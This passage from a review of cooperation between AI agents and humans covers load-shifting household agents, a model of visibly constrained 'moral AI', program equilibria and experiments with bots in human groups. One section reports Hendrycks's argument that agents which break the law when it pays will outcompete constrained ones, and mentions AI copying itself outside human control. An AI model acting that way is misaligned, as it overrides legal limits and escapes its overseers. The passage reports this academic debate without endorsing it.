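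When adopters are rare, they pay slightly less on average than non-adopters, because nearly all non-adopters deal with each other and pay 1. Each adopter still pays more than the neighbour it deals with. As adoption grows, more non-adopters have a neighbour who waits first, and eventually not adopting becomes cheaper than adopting.

| δ (with p = 0.5) | Share of adopters at which adopting stops being cheaper | Average cost at that share |
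|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3% | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 47% | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 92% | 0.75 |

This is a snowdrift game. Adoption can start with a single household, without a cluster, but it stops before everyone has joined. The resulting mix of households with and without the agent is stable whether people copy those who pay less or weigh their own options. At δ = 0.95, this mix achieves almost the full saving. At δ = 0.51, adoption would stall at 3% of households and bring little benefit. In a very small group, people who copy others would drop the agent because they pay more than the neighbour they wait for.

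Adoption can also depend on the share of adopters in the opposite way. Miorandi and De Pellegrini, in *Demand-Side Management in Smart Grids*, modelled households that copy each other's choice to use or not use a load-shifting agent. Using one causes a fixed discomfort and earns a discount that depends on how many others use it. If the discount grows with adoption, because an operator can do more with many flexible households than with a few, the agents spread only when their starting share is above a tipping point. In simulations of 100 households, this point was near 55%, and the agents died out from a starting share of 30% and took over from 75%. If the discount shrinks as adoption grows, the population settles at a stable mix of users and non-users. In their example, 40% of households ended up using the agent whether the starting share was 10%, 45% or 90%.

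Those results assume that non-adopters' costs never change, which rules out free-riding. That assumption is reasonable if an operator can reserve the discount for participants. On an open market, cheaper power at busy hours benefits everyone who uses it, so the agent would spread by copying only if adopters gained more than non-adopters.

### Schemes that ask less of a household

In the turn-taking game, a household that waits while its neighbour stays put pays more than if both had used the busy hour. Much of this dilemma disappears if moving an appliance to a cheaper hour often pays for itself. *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2011) simulated 5,000 British homes under that assumption, with agents that consider only their own household's cost and comfort. Households with agents saved more than those without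 at every level of adoption, so adoption spread to everyone.

These agents need to avoid all changing their plans at once. When every agent revised its heating plan every day, they all moved to the same cheap hours and created a new peak. The *load factor*, which is average demand divided by peak demand, averaged 0.55, compared with 0.60 before the agents did anything. When each agent had only a 5% chance of revising its heating plan on a given day, and changed its appliance times gradually, the load factor rose to 0.76, about as high as a central planner could have achieved. These slower changes had the same effect as taking turns, without requiring households to trust one another. Peak household demand fell by up to 17%.

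The savings from shifting electricity use to cheap hours can be small, however. Using one day of real prices from Illinois, Miorandi and De Pellegrini estimated that a household which knew future prices perfectly would save about 8%, but that peak demand would rise by more than half if every household did the same. They held prices fixed, so the 8% applies to an early adopter on a grid where few others respond. If early adopters use up the cheap hours, later ones will save less.

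Households could also exchange favours. In *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2020), agents swap time slots and keep track of who has helped them. *Selfish* agents accept a swap only if it gets them a slot they want, while *social* agents also accept one to repay an earlier favour, provided they don't lose a slot they want. When agents copied more successful agents, the social ones outcompeted the selfish ones.

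*Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption Using Multi-Agent Systems* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2022), a follow-up with 96 households, compared purely social populations with purely selfish ones. Each household wanted four one-hour slots a day and received four at random. After the first day of swapping, households had 70% of the slots they wanted in social populations and 68% in selfish ones. After 100 days, the social populations had reached 83%, while the selfish ones had not noticeably improved. The benefit took time to appear because households had no favours to repay at the start.

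A social agent never gives up anything its owner wants, so it loses nothing by repaying a favour. Social agents therefore gain a foothold much more easily than in the turn-taking game, where somebody must accept a worse hour today for a better one tomorrow. Selfish agents can still exploit them a little, because any accepted request is recorded as a favour, even one that a selfish agent accepted purely for its own benefit, and a social agent will later repay it. But a selfish agent gets no repayment from agents it has never helped, which limits how much it can take.

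Such mixtures didn't last in the simulations, because each run continued until all households were social or all were selfish. A mixture of households with and without the turn-taking agent could last longer, because the agent benefits a household most when few others have it. If p is below δ, turn-taking could also outlast the internal reward that started it. Waiting in turn is then in each household's own interest once the neighbour does the same, so a manufacturer could remove the reward after the households had settled into alternating. If p is above δ, households stop waiting their turn when the reward is removed.

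## An AI that binds its user to cooperate, and why demand for it can vanish

The household agents cooperated because of an internal reward that no neighbour could see. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study an AI that is visibly restricted to cooperating, which changes how others treat its user. Two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once, each through an AI. A *moral AI* can only cooperate, while an *unconstrained AI* does whatever its user wants. Each person first picks one of the two free of charge, sees which one the other picked, and then plays.

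The restriction works like money placed in escrow, except that it binds only one side. The other person may have promised nothing.

A share x of people are *conditional cooperators*, who are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return, and the rest are selfish. Nobody can see which type a stranger is, but everybody knows x. Ao and Wu's example uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Conditional cooperators also get a moral bonus of b = 3 when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting a cooperator.

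### When people cooperate with and without the AI

Without the AI, selfish people always defect. A conditional cooperator who expects the stranger to cooperate with probability q values cooperating at 6q and defecting at 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating is at least as good if q is at least 1/2. Since only conditional cooperators might cooperate, cooperation requires them to make up at least half of the population. Even then, everyone may defect because everyone expects others to.

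Now suppose that conditional cooperators make up less than half and one of them picks the moral AI. Other conditional cooperators see that this person can't defect, so they cooperate. The adopter gets 6 from each of them, where both would otherwise have defected for 1. Against a selfish person, the adopter gets 0 instead of 1. Adopting is worthwhile if 5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6. In general, the thresholds are

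$$\text{without the AI: } x \ge \frac{P-S}{R+b-T+P-S} \qquad \text{with the AI: } x > \frac{P-S}{R+b-S}$$

Between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI produces cooperation that could not exist without it. This range narrows as the bonus b grows. The thresholds are about 20% and nearly 100% when b is barely above 2, the minimum for a conditional cooperator, and 10% and 17% when b is 7. The AI therefore matters most to people whose conscience only just outweighs the temptation to defect.

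A lone adopter gains, so there is no invasion barrier once x exceeds 1/6. But not every conditional cooperator adopts. The AI helps its user only against conditional cooperators who don't have it, because those who do will cooperate anyway. Let m be the share of conditional cooperators who adopt. Adoption stops growing when the remaining gain equals the loss to selfish people:

$$5x(1-m) = 1-x$$

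At x = 0.4, this gives m = 0.7, so 70% of conditional cooperators use the moral AI, or 28% of the whole population.

Ao and Wu prove that selfish people never adopt the moral AI in any equilibrium of the basic model. At x = 0.4, a selfish person who was the only adopter would earn 1.2 instead of 1, because conditional cooperators would trust them. But conditional cooperators have more to gain from adopting, and when they do, those who remain free to defect have people they can easily exploit. At 70% adoption, a selfish person would earn 1.2 with the AI and 2.12 without it.

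### Who gains

The table shows material payoffs, which leave out the moral bonus. Everyone would earn 1 without the AI.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them who adopt | Adopters earn | Conditional cooperators without the AI earn | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
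| 16.7% | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first adopters earn 1.2, while their neighbours earn about 1. Once more than 5% of the population has the AI, selfish people earn more than adopters. At 40% adoption, conditional cooperators earn 1.31 on average. Everyone gains in absolute terms, but adopters gain the least.

When conditional cooperators make up less than a third of the population, adopters lose materially in absolute terms, but they keep the AI because they value the cooperation itself. At x = 0.3, an adopter earns 0.9 but values the outcome at 1.8, counting the bonus. The selfish people they meet get richer, and the population's average earnings still exceed 1.

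### How success reduces demand

The mixture is stable as long as x is fixed. Ao and Wu then let x change slowly, assuming that preferences become more common when the people who hold them earn more. Selfish people earn more at every x above 1/6, so conditional cooperators become rarer. As they do, the moral AI benefits its users less, and fewer people choose it. This continues until x approaches 1/6 and adoption approaches zero, at which point everyone defects and earns 1 again.

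Without the AI, a population with 40% conditional cooperators would have kept all of them. They would have defected like everyone else, so their preferences would not have put them at a disadvantage. The AI lets them act on those preferences, which exposes them to selection. A population that started above 50% could have lost conditional cooperators even without the AI, because selfish people can exploit ordinary cooperation too, but the loss would have stopped once conditional cooperators fell to 50%.

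Ao and Wu don't say how long this takes, and the time depends heavily on how preferences spread. Under the replicator dynamics, the fall in adoption from 70% to 10% of conditional cooperators takes about 320 generations, or some 8,000 years, if children inherit their parents' preferences and each extra unit of average payoff means 1% more surviving children. It takes about 32 years if each person instead compares earnings with one random other person every year, and takes on that person's values with a probability of 10% for each unit of difference in earnings. Biological inheritance is too slow to matter for any AI product, while imitation is fast enough but requires people to change their values quite readily for money.

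### When the AI is hard to see or easy to bypass

The AI helps its user only if others can recognise it. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, under which an AI agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't yet certify what the agent is unable to do. Ao and Wu therefore also consider a version in which each person sees the other's AI only with probability ρ. In the example, the adoption threshold becomes 1/(6ρ) when ρ is above 1/3.

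At ρ = 0.5, conditional cooperators must make up a third of the population before anyone adopts. When they make up 40%, only a third of them adopt, compared with 70% under full visibility. Their share also stops falling at 33% instead of 17%, so more of them remain, but they all end up defecting.

The opposite happens if the restriction occasionally fails. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to choose with probability ε, and the other person can't tell when it does. In the example, conditional cooperators still trust the AI enough to cooperate with it as long as ε is below 1/3. At ε = 0.1, adoption at x = 0.4 rises from 70% to 83%, and the threshold falls slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%.

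A user who is free to defect loses nothing to a selfish person, which makes the AI more attractive. But the user can't distinguish selfish people from conditional cooperators who have the unconstrained AI, and in the model defects against both. Some of the extra adoption therefore comes from people who sometimes cheat those who trusted their AI. Freedom to defect also lets demand survive when conditional cooperators are rarer.

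### Refusing a partner

In the basic model, people have to play with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which each person can see the other's AI and then decline to play, which gives both a fixed payoff o. In one equilibrium of this version, everybody, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI, refuses anyone who doesn't have it, and earns 3. With o = 0.5, a person who switched to the unconstrained AI would be refused by everyone and earn 0.5. Conditional cooperators and selfish people earn the same, so selection favors neither type. This equilibrium exists however rare conditional cooperators are, provided that people assume anyone without the moral AI is selfish.

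The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. With o = 0.5 and x = 0.4, the mixture with 70% adoption also remains an equilibrium. One in six people without the moral AI is a conditional cooperator, so an adopter values playing with someone who lacks it at 6 × 1/6 = 1. Refusing is worth only 0.5, so the adopter accepts and selfish people keep their advantage.

Refusing to play with non-adopters can even prolong the decline of conditional cooperators. When they make up between about 8% and 17% of the population, there is an equilibrium in which all of them adopt the AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people play among themselves. At a share of 10% (x = 0.1), conditional cooperators earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95, because adopters rarely meet anyone they will play with. In the basic model, nobody would adopt at this share and selection would have stopped.

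For adoption to spread from a population of defectors to everyone, adopters must first get past an invasion barrier. If a share y of people adopt and refuse to interact with everyone else, adopters earn 3y + 0.5(1 − y), while the others earn 0.5y + (1 − y). Adopters therefore do better once y exceeds 1/6, whatever their preferences. The barrier vanishes if the payoff from refusing, o, is at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection. A platform could therefore help a great deal by reducing what people lose when they refuse an interaction.

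A law that required both sides to use the moral AI would also give everyone a payoff of 3 and stop selection, without anyone having to refuse. If a later government repealed the law, conditional cooperators would be as common as they were when it began.

### What the decline depends on

The result depends on selection following material payoff. With the moral bonus included, conditional cooperators get 2.4 at x = 0.4 and selfish people get 2.12. In the equilibrium described here, conditional cooperators are ahead on this measure at every x above 1/6. If people adopted the values of those who seemed most content, conditional cooperation would therefore spread, and so would demand for the AI. It is hard to say which measure is more realistic. People can see wealth more easily than contentment, and satisfaction has no obvious common scale across people with different values. But parents, schools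 and religions also pass on values for reasons other than income.

The model also omits how using the AI might change a person. Ao and Wu point to experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which people asked a machine for more dishonest behaviour when they could give it a general goal than when they had to specify each action. An AI that forbids defection could strengthen or weaken its user's own habit of cooperating.

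Random matching with hidden preferences matters just as much. A selfish person can always choose the same AI as a conditional cooperator, defect whenever the AI allows it, and earn at least as much money. Earlier theory included a similar result about hidden preferences in general. The new finding is that the AI causes selection to act on preferences that previously had no effect on behaviour.

Selfish preferences need not win if people can choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) covers stable matches, in which no two people would both rather leave their partners and play with each other. Purely selfish people can get stuck in poor outcomes, while people who care only about a pair's total payoff may accept too small a share of it. When preferences are hidden, the type that prevails values only dealings with its own kind and maximises the joint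 payoff in them. Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner takes no effort, so their result probably overstates how well people can sort themselves.

Partial sorting by type of AI would stop the decline in the example. Suppose a fraction a of each person's meetings are with people who use the same type of AI, and the rest are random. At x = 0.4, all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI once a exceeds about 11%. They then earn 3a + 1.2(1 − a) on average, compared with a + 2.6(1 − a) for selfish people. The two are equal at a = 41%. Above that, selfish people adopt it as well, because they would otherwise meet other defectors too often. Conditional cooperators and selfish people then earn the same, as they do with refusal.

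When people interact repeatedly, tit for tat can give even selfish people a reason to cooperate, and it exposes its user to far less exploitation than an AI that can only cooperate. Ao and Wu's AI is therefore mainly useful between strangers who are unlikely to meet again.

### Does competition favour AI without constraints?

The idea that constrained AI will lose out is older than this model. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI because AI agents vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that may never break it. The less constrained agent can obey the law almost all the time and break it when that pays. Companies that use it will do better, and others will copy them. The change could be rapid because developers can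 produce new versions of AI far faster than humans reproduce.

This argument assumes that other people's behaviour is fixed. In Ao and Wu's model, losing an option changes how others respond. Against a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, the moral AI earns 3 while another unconstrained AI earns 1, so the first adopters at x = 0.4 earn more than non-adopters. At 70% adoption, however, both groups that use the unconstrained AI earn more than adopters, which is consistent with Hendrycks's argument. The moral AI survives for a time because its buyers want cooperation as well as money. A company that judged the two systems by profit alone would drop the moral one sooner.

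Hendrycks discusses several remedies that resemble parts of Ao and Wu's model. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that removes unacceptable actions before the agent can take them, and the moral AI is restricted this way by definition. Another is an institution in which cooperators band together against exploiters, as people in the model do when they refuse anyone without the moral AI. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect people only as long as AIs have something to gain from them. The model doesn't cover that concern, because both of its AIs only carry out what people want.

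In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and breeders have often selected for obedience. Competition can also favour safety, as in aviation, which became safer partly because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. They also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves without human control.

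The dispute has continued. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish settings where humans control how AI reproduces from open settings where they don't. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts the distinction but considers the open setting further away than they do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that a threat of irreversible damage justifies precautions before the evidence is complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable criteria for deciding when an AI deployment has become able to evolve.

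Ao and Wu's example doesn't fit neatly on either side. People fully control which AI spreads, as in breeding, yet the constrained AI disappears because the buyers change. So evidence that customers want safe AI now doesn't settle whether they will keep wanting it.

### Programs that cooperate only with their own kind

The moral AI can be exploited because it cooperates with everyone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. Ao and Wu's AI avoids this limitation only because some people are already willing to cooperate.

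*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how a conditional commitment could work between selfish players who meet once. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's text before acting. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Then both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a *program equilibrium*.

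Under this rule, programs that have the same policy but different text will defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and related work address this practical weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which gives the example of one program written in C++ and another in Python, replaces the comparison of texts with proofs about how the other program will behave.

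*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that run each other instead. In the simplest case, a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs keep simulating each other until one cooperates outright, and then each earlier simulation copies that cooperation. With ε = 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average. With three players, each simulation can start nearly two more on average, so the simple version may never finish.

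The table compares these designs with the moral AI, using the same payoffs.

| AI | Earns against its own kind | Earns against a defector | The defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral AI | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperates with exact copies | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulates the other, ε = 5% | 3 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

In Ao and Wu's population, an AI that cooperates only with its own kind would remove the advantage of staying selfish and unconstrained. If a share z of people used it and everyone else defected, users would earn 1 + 2z and others would earn 1. Selfish people would adopt it to earn more, and conditional cooperators would then earn as much as selfish people, so selection between the two types would stop. The first user would neither gain nor lose, so even a small price for the AI could prevent adoption from starting unless several people adopted it together.

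People can also bind themselves to cooperate without computer programs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer who cooperates only with another lawyer of the same kind. If fees are negligible, hiring such a lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does.

A developer who can make an AI's restriction visible could probably also make the AI adapt to what it observes about its counterpart. This is a serious objection to predicting that moral AI will generally disappear, but it applies less to moral rules meant to hold with every counterpart. A rule never to deceive is stronger than a rule to be honest only with honest counterparts, and Ao and Wu's warning is most relevant to the stronger rule.

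Conditional programs don't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 1 in this game. For example, two programs could have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate half the time. The first would average 1.5 and the second 4, and neither could gain by submitting a different program. Whoever writes the standard program can therefore take most of the benefit of cooperation.

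## Experiments that put cooperative machines into groups of people

The models so far make assumptions about how people respond to cooperative machines. Samaritan AIs raise cooperation only if people copy them, and AIs that reward cooperators work only if people notice the reward and want it. Real people might do neither, and they might take what a cooperative machine gives them without feeling obliged to return it. Experiments with real money give some idea of how common each response is, although most last less than an hour and involve strangers online.

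### Bots that set an example

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 groups of 16. Each person had about 4.4 human neighbours on average in a network. In each of 30 rounds, a person either cooperated with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them. After each round, people saw what their neighbours had done, and a few people could drop or add a neighbour.

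In groups without bots, cooperation fell from 65% in the first round to 36% in the last. In most of the other groups, every person had one bot as a neighbour. These groups had as many bots as people, but each bot had only one connection, so bots made up 18% of a typical person's neighbours. Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played tit for tat noticeably changed the decline.

The models would have predicted both failures. Someone with 5.4 neighbours pays 27 cents to cooperate, and a tit-for-tat bot returns only 10 cents of that in the next round. If only the bots reciprocated, they would have to make up half of a person's neighbours before cooperating paid off, which is the c/b threshold for Discriminatory AIs. For bots that always cooperate, the Samaritan formula gives full cooperation at a share of 18% only if βc is below about 0.2, meaning that payoffs hardly affect people's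 choices.

This result counts against the role-model assumption, at least in its strong form. People in these groups didn't know that some of their neighbours were bots, so a reluctance to copy machines can't explain it. They may still have imitated the bots a little, since eight groups per condition are too few to reveal a small effect.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed artificial players that gave everything or nothing among people on a network. People generally behaved like conditional cooperators, giving more when their neighbors gave more. The shape of the network made no significant difference to average contributions, even when it consisted of separate cliques. A clique helps cooperators only if it keeps defectors out, and a network with fixed positions doesn't do that.

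### Bots that help people change partners

Shirado and Christakis also tested bots that gave their human neighbour an extra chance each round to change a connection to another person. The neighbour could ignore the offer. These bots also always cooperated, so the groups differed only in what the bots offered.

| What the bots offered | People cooperating in round 1 | People cooperating in round 30 |
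|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65% | 36% |
| Adding a cooperator as a neighbour | 70% | 32% |
| Adding or dropping a random person | 67% | 68% |
| Dropping a neighbour who had defected | 60% | 79% |

Introducing people to cooperators backfired because it gave defectors more people to exploit. Bots that helped people drop defectors had the opposite effect. Cooperators ended up next to each other and gradually earned more than defectors, which didn't happen in the other groups. These bots therefore created assortment, which the bots that only set an example could not do.

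Some of the benefit came from having more opportunities to change partners. Compared with the decline in cooperation in groups without bots, random offers made a difference of about 30 percentage points, and offers to drop defectors made a difference of about 48. The number of connections fell at first, so cooperators had fewer neighbours to help, and the rate of cooperation overstates the early benefit to the group. The number of connections later recovered to the level of the groups without bots.

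In eight further groups, Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The bots' offers to drop defectors still raised cooperation. This is less surprising than it would be for a bot that sets an example, because the offers are useful to people even if they don't admire the bot or feel indebted to it.

A single bot with five connections improved cooperation among 16 people. It left neighbours who defected, sought out cooperators, and offered them the chance to drop defecting neighbours or, if they had none, to meet another cooperator. In later rounds, more than half of its interventions were introductions to cooperators, the kind of offer that had done harm when bots relied on it from the start. By then the bot had moved to the edge of the network, and Shirado and Christakis conclude that people were maintaining the cooperative conditions by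 themselves, though they didn't test this by removing the bot.

The same researchers had earlier studied a task in which everyone wants the same outcome. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), they recruited 4,000 people for 230 networks of 20 players. Each player chose one of three colours. The goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner the group achieved it. Groups often got stuck in a position that no single player could improve. Of 30 groups without bots, 20 finished within the five minutes allowed, with a median time of 232 seconds.

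Other groups had three bots, or 15% of the players. When these bots occupied the best-connected positions and chose a random colour 10% of the time, 17 of 20 groups finished, and the median time fell to 103 seconds. Bots with no randomness made people experiment less, so conflicts lasted longer, and bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference. In a separate test with 340 people who knew about the bots, groups finished about as quickly.

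Han and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that simple agents can move people towards "cooperative and coordinated outcomes". It is good evidence for coordination, because the bots changed how people played with each other, not just with the bots. But it provides little evidence about whether machines can persuade people to accept a loss, because nobody in the colour game could gain at another player's expense.

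### People who exploit a machine partner

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, studied what people do when they can gain at a cooperative machine's expense. Across nine experiments, nearly 2,000 people each played one game with one partner, knowing whether the partner was a human or an AI. In the first experiments, the instructions described the AI as developed to reason similarly to humans, and it cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

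In the *trust game*, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. The *reciprocity game* adds a step. The partner takes a risk that can benefit only the participant, and the participant then decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. The table shows how often people cooperated.

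| Game and role | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Snowdrift game | 69% | 56% |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the first four rows, people earn more by defecting against a partner who cooperates, and they cooperated less with AIs than with people. In the last two, cooperating with a cooperative partner is in their own interest, and whether the partner was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Distrust can't explain the gap, because 83% of second players in the trust game had expected an AI to cooperate and 79% had expected a person to. In the reciprocity game, people also felt less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than about exploiting a kind person.

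The evidence is strongest in the trust game, where the second player knows that the first has already cooperated. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are statistically significant in the one-sided tests that Karpus and colleagues used, but both would narrowly miss the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

Four of the nine experiments were replications with 636 people and different descriptions of the AI. Half the participants were told that the AI was earning money for an institution, and the rest were told nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the AI in the trust game. In the snowdrift game, they cooperated with it more than in the original experiments, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

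Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, recruited 600 people in Japan to play the same games and compared them with the American participants from 2021. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

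Karpus and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan. The ten-point gap in the trust game there isn't statistically significant, but with about 150 second players the study is too small to rule out a substantial effect. There is stronger evidence that the countries differ, since the gap in the trust game was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States, although the prisoner's dilemma alone doesn't establish such a difference.

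The difference between the countries could decide whether a cooperative machine makes money for its owner. A first player who always trusts does better than the safe 30 points if at least 43% of second players cooperate. At the American cooperation rates, a person who always trusts would earn about 53 points, but an AI that does the same would earn about 24, less than the safe option. In Japan, the AI would earn about 39, which is more than the safe option.

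These experiments don't quite represent delegated agents, because when someone exploits a delegated agent, its user bears the loss. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that earning money for an institution isn't the same as benefiting a particular person. People may well treat an agent better if they know it acts for their neighbour.

### A mixed group in which the label didn't matter

Mutzner and colleagues got a different result in a public goods experiment in which three people played with one bot. They told about half of the participants that the bot was an AI and the rest that it was a human.

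People contributed about 40 to 50 of their 100 tokens per round at first and about 30 to 40 by the end, both in groups with a supposed AI and in groups without one. After adjustment for earlier contributions, people in groups with a supposed AI gave half a token less, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.9 tokens less to 2.9 more. People gave more after other members had given more, and they tended to repeat their own earlier contributions. In a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards, people from both kinds of group cooperated about equally often.

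Mutzner and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on behaviour rather than identity. Here behaviour means that of the whole group, because the bot's own rule made no significant difference either. However, their statistical model is a poor test of the rule because it adjusts for what the other members gave in the previous round, which is the main way a generous or stingy bot would influence people. The unadjusted averages are more informative, but they also differ by only a few tokens. Groups with a bot that never contributed even gave slightly more than groups with a bot that matched the average.

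About 19% of participants said they had doubted the description of their group. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusion about the label.

### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect how people treat a machine.

| | Exploitation experiments | Experiment with mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Other players | one machine | two people and one machine |
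| Rounds | one | ten |
| What people know about the machine's choice | sometimes that it has cooperated | only the group's total |
| Who loses if the participant defects | the machine | two people and the machine |

Both studies labelled the machine, so labelling alone can't explain the different results. The difference in the last row probably matters most, because someone who doesn't care what happens to a machine can exploit it in a pair without hurting another person. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, they can't withhold money from the bot without also withholding it from two people.

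A rough calculation suggests that the two results are compatible. In the prisoner's dilemma of Karpus and colleagues, the whole benefit of cooperating goes to the partner, and Americans cooperated about 27% less often when the partner was an AI. In the mixed group, the AI receives only a third of what a contribution gives to others. If the reduction is proportional, people should contribute about 9% less, or 3.7 tokens out of a typical 41, which is just inside the confidence interval. The 55% reduction in the trust game would imply a drop of about 7 tokens, which is outside the interval. However, second players in the trust game know that their partner has cooperated, and people in the mixed group do not.

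Mutzner and colleagues point to work by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which participants believed that everyone else in their group was a machine. These participants cooperated less than people in human groups, and only the combination of rewards and punishments from other players closed the gap. Playing in a group is therefore not enough to make people cooperate with machines as much as they do with people. The presence of other people in the group seems to matter more.

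Repetition can protect a machine from exploitation even in a pair. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and could chat with it. The study compared them with 108 people from an earlier experiment who had played with each other. People cooperated with the AI at high rates, but they relied on conditional rules and didn't develop the trust found between human partners. A selfish person has good reason to cooperate with an agent that retaliates, so this cooperation doesn't contradict the exploitation in one-shot games.

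Labelling a machine as artificial can also work in its favour. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) studied how much extra effort people put in to compensate for teammates. People put in about a third less extra effort when the teammates had human-like cues than when a label identified them as artificial. People may feel less satisfaction in making up for a person who could have worked harder.

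### When other people may consult an AI

Machines can also affect cooperation without taking part. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who couldn't use AI themselves but knew whether other members of their group were allowed to consult it. Knowing that others might consult it reduced contributions in a public goods game and effort in a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort in the group determines how well everyone does.

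Atella-Suri and Kube found that participants expected lower contributions from people who might consult AI and felt more distant from them. The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed, so participants were still about as willing to match what they expected others to contribute. This differs from the exploitation experiments, where people expected as much cooperation from AIs as from humans but still cooperated less with the AIs.

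Such an effect on expectations could be a serious obstacle for delegated agents. A household that gets a cooperative agent may seem less cooperative to neighbours who know only that it uses AI. The visible restriction in Ao and Wu's model would address this problem, because neighbours could see that the agent must cooperate. In Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, people knew that others might take advice from an AI but not what it would recommend.

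### How the share of machines matters

The models' thresholds are for the share of machines in a group, but most of these experiments don't vary that share. Han and colleagues recommend experiments that do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (September 2026) used a two-road traffic game in which 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 players were AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), the share ranged from zero to 75%, but the 79 people in this comparison were trying to agree on shared descriptions, which isn't a social dilemma. Only six were in the condition with 75% agents.

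None of these experiments tests whether people start to cooperate once the share of Discriminatory AIs exceeds c/b. Testing this in Shirado and Christakis's game would require groups in which tit-for-tat bots make up more than half of each person's neighbours.

### A steadfast minority over 20 days

The best evidence on whether a cooperative minority can last comes from an experiment with people, not machines. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played an average of 375 games each over 20 consecutive weekdays, with random anonymous partners. Every game had ten rounds, with payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

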